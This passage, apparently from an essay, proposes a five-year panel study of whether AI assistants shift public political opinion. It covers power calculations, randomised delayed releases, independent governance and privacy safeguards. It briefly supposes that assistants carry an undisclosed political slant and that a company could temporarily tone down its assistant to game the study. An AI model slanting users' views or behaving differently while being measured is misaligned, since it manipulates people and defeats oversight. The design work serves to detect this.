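Suppose that half the population supports a policy. Researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point change, using the usual 5 percent significance level. If they question different people each time, each sample needs

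n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is support and d is the change, both written as fractions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance of detection. The term p(1 − p) measures how much answers vary between people, and the 2 is there because both samples contain random error. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.02, n is 9,800. The standard formula taught by EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, gives the same answer.

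Interviewing the same people again multiplies this number by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their answers in the two waves. If r is 0.8, the study needs 9,800 × 0.2 = 1,960 people. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a correlation of 0.8 means that 90 percent of people give the same answer twice. A 2-point rise might then come from 6 percent moving towards the policy and 4 percent moving away.

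This detects a change but does not show whether AI caused it. To find that out, researchers must compare the change in two groups. Each group's change has its own random error, so each group needs twice as many people, or 3,920.

The correlation between answers five years apart is probably lower than 0.8. If it were 0.5, meaning a quarter of people changed their answer, the comparison would need 9,800 people in each group.

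Assigning whole towns to each group, to limit spillover, also increases the required sample size, though less if researchers question a few people in each of many towns. If 2 percent of the variation lies between towns, the sample must be 1.78 times as large with 40 people per town and about 5 times as large with 200. Dropout increases the required size further, because if a tenth of the panel leaves each year, only 59 percent will remain after five years.

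| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| Two separate samples | 9,800 in each |
| One group, interviewed twice | 1,960 |
| Change compared between two groups | 3,920 in each |
| The same comparison, with 40 people in each town | about 7,000 in each |
| The same, allowing for five years of dropout | about 11,800 in each at the start |

If people in the less exposed towns receive a quarter of the effect through spillover, a true 2-point effect will look like 1.5 points, and detecting it will take 1.8 times as many people.

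J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, advises starting with more people to make up for dropout, but this does not remove bias. In the Facebook experiment, 91 percent of those paid to stay away for six weeks completed the final survey, compared with 89 percent of the control group. Suppose the plan's two groups had the same gap, and the extra 2 percent all supported the policy. Support would look 1.1 points higher in the group with more responses, although nobody had changed their mind.

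Testing twelve questions separately would give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests were independent and nothing had changed. A strict correction would require about 75 percent more people. The plan avoids most of this increase by using one main test, based on the share of the twelve questions each person answers in the direction the assistants lean. Averaging cancels some of the random error. If changes on different questions have a correlation of 0.1, a panel that can detect a 2-point shift on one question can detect an average shift of about 0.84 points across all twelve.

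The separate questions remain as secondary tests, with an adjustment for their number. Allcott and colleagues made this adjustment when they found that people who left Facebook seemed slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The result would have been significant without the adjustment (p = 0.015), but the adjusted value was 0.076, above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

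The panel also measures the range of opinion by having people answer each question on a scale. If their answers roughly follow a bell curve, the panel could detect a difference in variance of about 9 percent between the groups.

### Linking opinions to use

Public collections of chatbot conversations cannot show a population's exposure. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* uses several of them but does not estimate how many AI users discuss politics, partly because some contain only conversations that people chose to make public. The plan is therefore to ask panel members for permission to count their conversations. Many will refuse. In the Facebook experiment, 5,691 of the 19,857 people in the main sample agreed to let researchers track their app and website use.

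Researchers need the date, topic, product and model version of each conversation, but not its text. Dates matter because the same number of messages can mean different things depending on how they are spread over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who mentions poor mental health ten times. In one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly conversations it may be a sign of serious trouble. The paper also recommends dynamic consent, which lets participants revise their permission during a study.

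Adding noise to the counts protects people further. Suppose each phone reports whether its owner discussed politics with a chatbot that week, but gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, at random. If 40 percent of phones report "yes", the true share is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50, or 30 percent. Nobody can be sure from one report what its owner did, but matching the precision of reports without noise requires between four and five times as many people.

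People who know that researchers are counting their conversations may use chatbots differently. A randomly chosen part of the panel should therefore answer the surveys without being tracked, to show whether tracking changes the answers.

### Random delay and sentinel towns

The plan needs about 350 towns or city districts, with 40 people in each. The main test is a delayed release, in which half of these places, chosen at random, get a major new feature a year after the others. If the delay creates a 60-percentage-point gap in use of the feature, an average difference of 0.84 points between the groups corresponds to a 1.4-point effect on the people whose use was changed by the delay.

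If no company agrees, researchers can offer free subscriptions and training to panel members in half the towns. This test is much weaker, because if the offer raises daily use by only 15 points, the smallest detectable effect on those new users is 5.6 points. J-PAL notes that researchers commonly underestimate how much low take-up reduces statistical power. But the subscriptions could continue for five years, and few companies would hold back a feature for that long.

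Neither version would show which part of using AI had changed people's minds. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment reveals the effect of being assigned to a conversation, not the effect of what was said in it. For example, opinions might change because an assistant is slanted, or because its users read less news.

Case studies can help separate such explanations, and disease surveillance offers a model for them. Health agencies track influenza through a fixed set of doctors' practices, called sentinel sites, which regularly report how many patients have flu-like symptoms and send swabs from some of them to a laboratory. In the plan, researchers return every spring to ten towns, eight chosen at random and two chosen because surveys reach few people there. They talk to residents, teachers and council staff, and write their account before they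 see the survey results. Ten towns are too few to provide a national average, but the visits can reveal changes that the questionnaire did not cover.

Each year an auditor also holds a sealed list of extra indicators, which the analysts open only after the data are in. Public text suits this well because it is archived, so researchers can decide in 2030 to count a certain argument in letters to newspapers and still measure how common it was in 2021. A secret survey question has no earlier answers to compare with, unless a small random group answered it at the start.

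### Rules fixed in advance

The 2020 study is a good model for methods but a poorer one for independence. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed it for three years, calls the work trustworthy but does not want others to copy the arrangement. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes his conclusion that "independence by permission is not independent at all". In Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explains that Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid for the study and that the outside academics had no access to raw data on individual users.

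Wagner also says that Meta's researchers recommended first finishing the experiments they had expected to show the smallest effects. This may have been innocent, since those experiments were also the quickest to analyse. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook was not the problem while slower papers were still unfinished.

Under the plan, the national statistics office conducts the interviews and a separate trustee holds the usage counts. Two university teams analyse the data independently. A board with no company members publishes all the main results on a date set before the study begins. AI companies pay for the work through a levy that a research council administers, so they cannot choose the researchers.

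Companies may object to a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. The academics in 2020 had the same agreement with Meta, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The board must also tell the public when a company withholds data. Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ* describes a similar duty in an earlier scheme for sharing Facebook data.

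The board commits itself in advance to a response for each possible result of the main test.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Interval includes zero and stays within 2 points of it | Publish as evidence against a large effect |
| Interval includes zero but extends beyond 2 points | Publish as inconclusive, not as "no effect" |
| Interval excludes zero | Repeat the test with the next delayed feature, in newly drawn towns |
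| The repeat finds a shift in the same direction | Outside testers look for the cause, using the company's records of model changes |
| Both shifts are at least 2 points and testers find an undisclosed slant | The regulator orders the company to correct or disclose it |

A shift in opinion alone does not justify intervention, because people may have learned something true. *DeliberationBench* compares opinion changes after talking to an AI with those in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss proposals using balanced information. In its experiment, some participants discussed a proposal with one of six models, while a control group chatted about travel. The board could organise a deliberative poll on any question where opinion had shifted. If the citizens' opinions moved the same way, the board would have less reason for concern, though whoever prepares the information can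 also be biased.

Measures will sometimes need replacing. Zvijac describes how drug smugglers who once landed small aircraft in Florida switched to dropping packages to speedboats, and later to routes through Central America and Mexico. Anyone still counting aircraft would have mistaken the change for a great success. The board may retire a measure for a stated reason, such as a law that settles the issue it covers, but must run the old and new versions together for two waves. It may not retire a measure in the year after an unwelcome result. The board also keeps a public list of everything it has measured.

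### Testing the plan against old failures

The sealed indicators make *gaming* harder, and no company controls the survey. But a company could make its assistant more careful during the study, and the town comparison would not reveal this if the company did it everywhere.

Publishing full distributions and results for groups chosen in advance should prevent most *misleading aggregation*. The main score should never appear alone. For example, in the Facebook experiment, leaving the platform had little effect on an overall index of political knowledge, but people knew less about recent news and may have become better at recognising false stories.

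Two analysis teams and a fixed publication date reduce optimism bias. Researchers may also be biased toward finding an effect, since showing that AI manipulates a nation would greatly advance their careers. Each team should include someone who expects to find no effect.

The plan only partly solves the problem of *missing places*. Facebook invited 10.6 million users to its experiment and ended with a main sample of 19,857, or about 0.2 percent. The people in that sample were more liberal and more politically engaged than other users, and weighting could correct only for differences that the researchers had measured. Interviewing people in person at randomly chosen addresses should do much better, but some people will refuse every request.

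Like any comparison between groups, the plan also cannot identify influence that reaches everyone equally. The panel would record the resulting change accurately but would not show what caused it.

### Objections

The plan would *cost* about €7 million over five years, before salaries. This assumes that the panel starts with 23,600 people and loses a tenth each year, which would require about 110,000 interviews, at €200 for an interview in person and €30 for one online. Giving half the panel free subscriptions at €20 a month would add almost €12 million and provide weaker evidence than a delayed release, which costs researchers very little. A country that could not afford the full plan could start with 3,300 people for about €1 million. It could then detect a 2-point national change, but not determine whether AI caused it.

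*Models change more often than surveys are repeated*, so researchers can misread even a large experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, re-examined another experiment from the 2020 project, which compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. The usual feed had a 40.9 percent lower share of untrustworthy content. But Meta had made 63 temporary changes to that feed during the experiment, many of them to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent around that time, so the changes may explain much of the difference.

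The plan therefore requires companies to log every significant change to a model, with its date. These changes can also help test the main hypothesis. If it is right, and an update reverses an assistant's lean on one of the twelve questions, the assistant's heavy users should start to move the other way. Researchers could check for a large movement within months by running a short extra survey of a tenth of the panel.

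Speed of publication matters too. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effects of removing political advertisements before the 2020 election, but it appeared in March 2026, more than five years after the vote. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a tension in the whole project between precise estimates and broadly applicable knowledge. Companies would also have partly replaced the assistants studied under this plan by the time each year's results came out, but the results would still be recent enough for a regulator to use.

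The most serious objection is that the data could be misused. A record of what thousands of people believe, which assistants they use and when they changed their minds would be valuable to anyone who wanted to persuade them. Jasper and colleagues state that measuring the effects of influence helps an army plan its next operation, and they recommend profiling an audience to learn how to change its behaviour. A government could use the same methods on its own citizens.

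The plan limits this danger by keeping names, opinions and usage counts in three different organisations. It bans published results for groups smaller than 500 and estimates of how persuadable any individual is. The law that sets up the board should forbid ministries, parties and companies from using the data for persuasion, and should require the key linking the records to be deleted once the study ends. These measures protect individuals better than the public as a whole. If a published finding showed that a certain design moved opinion on immigration, a government would still learn how to do it.

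Jasper and colleagues assess an influence operation's activity, performance, effect, and success in reaching the desired result. A public monitor should assess only the first three, because measuring success would require someone to decide what citizens ought to believe. Under the plan, the regulator may act against an undisclosed slant in a product, but never to return public opinion to where it was.
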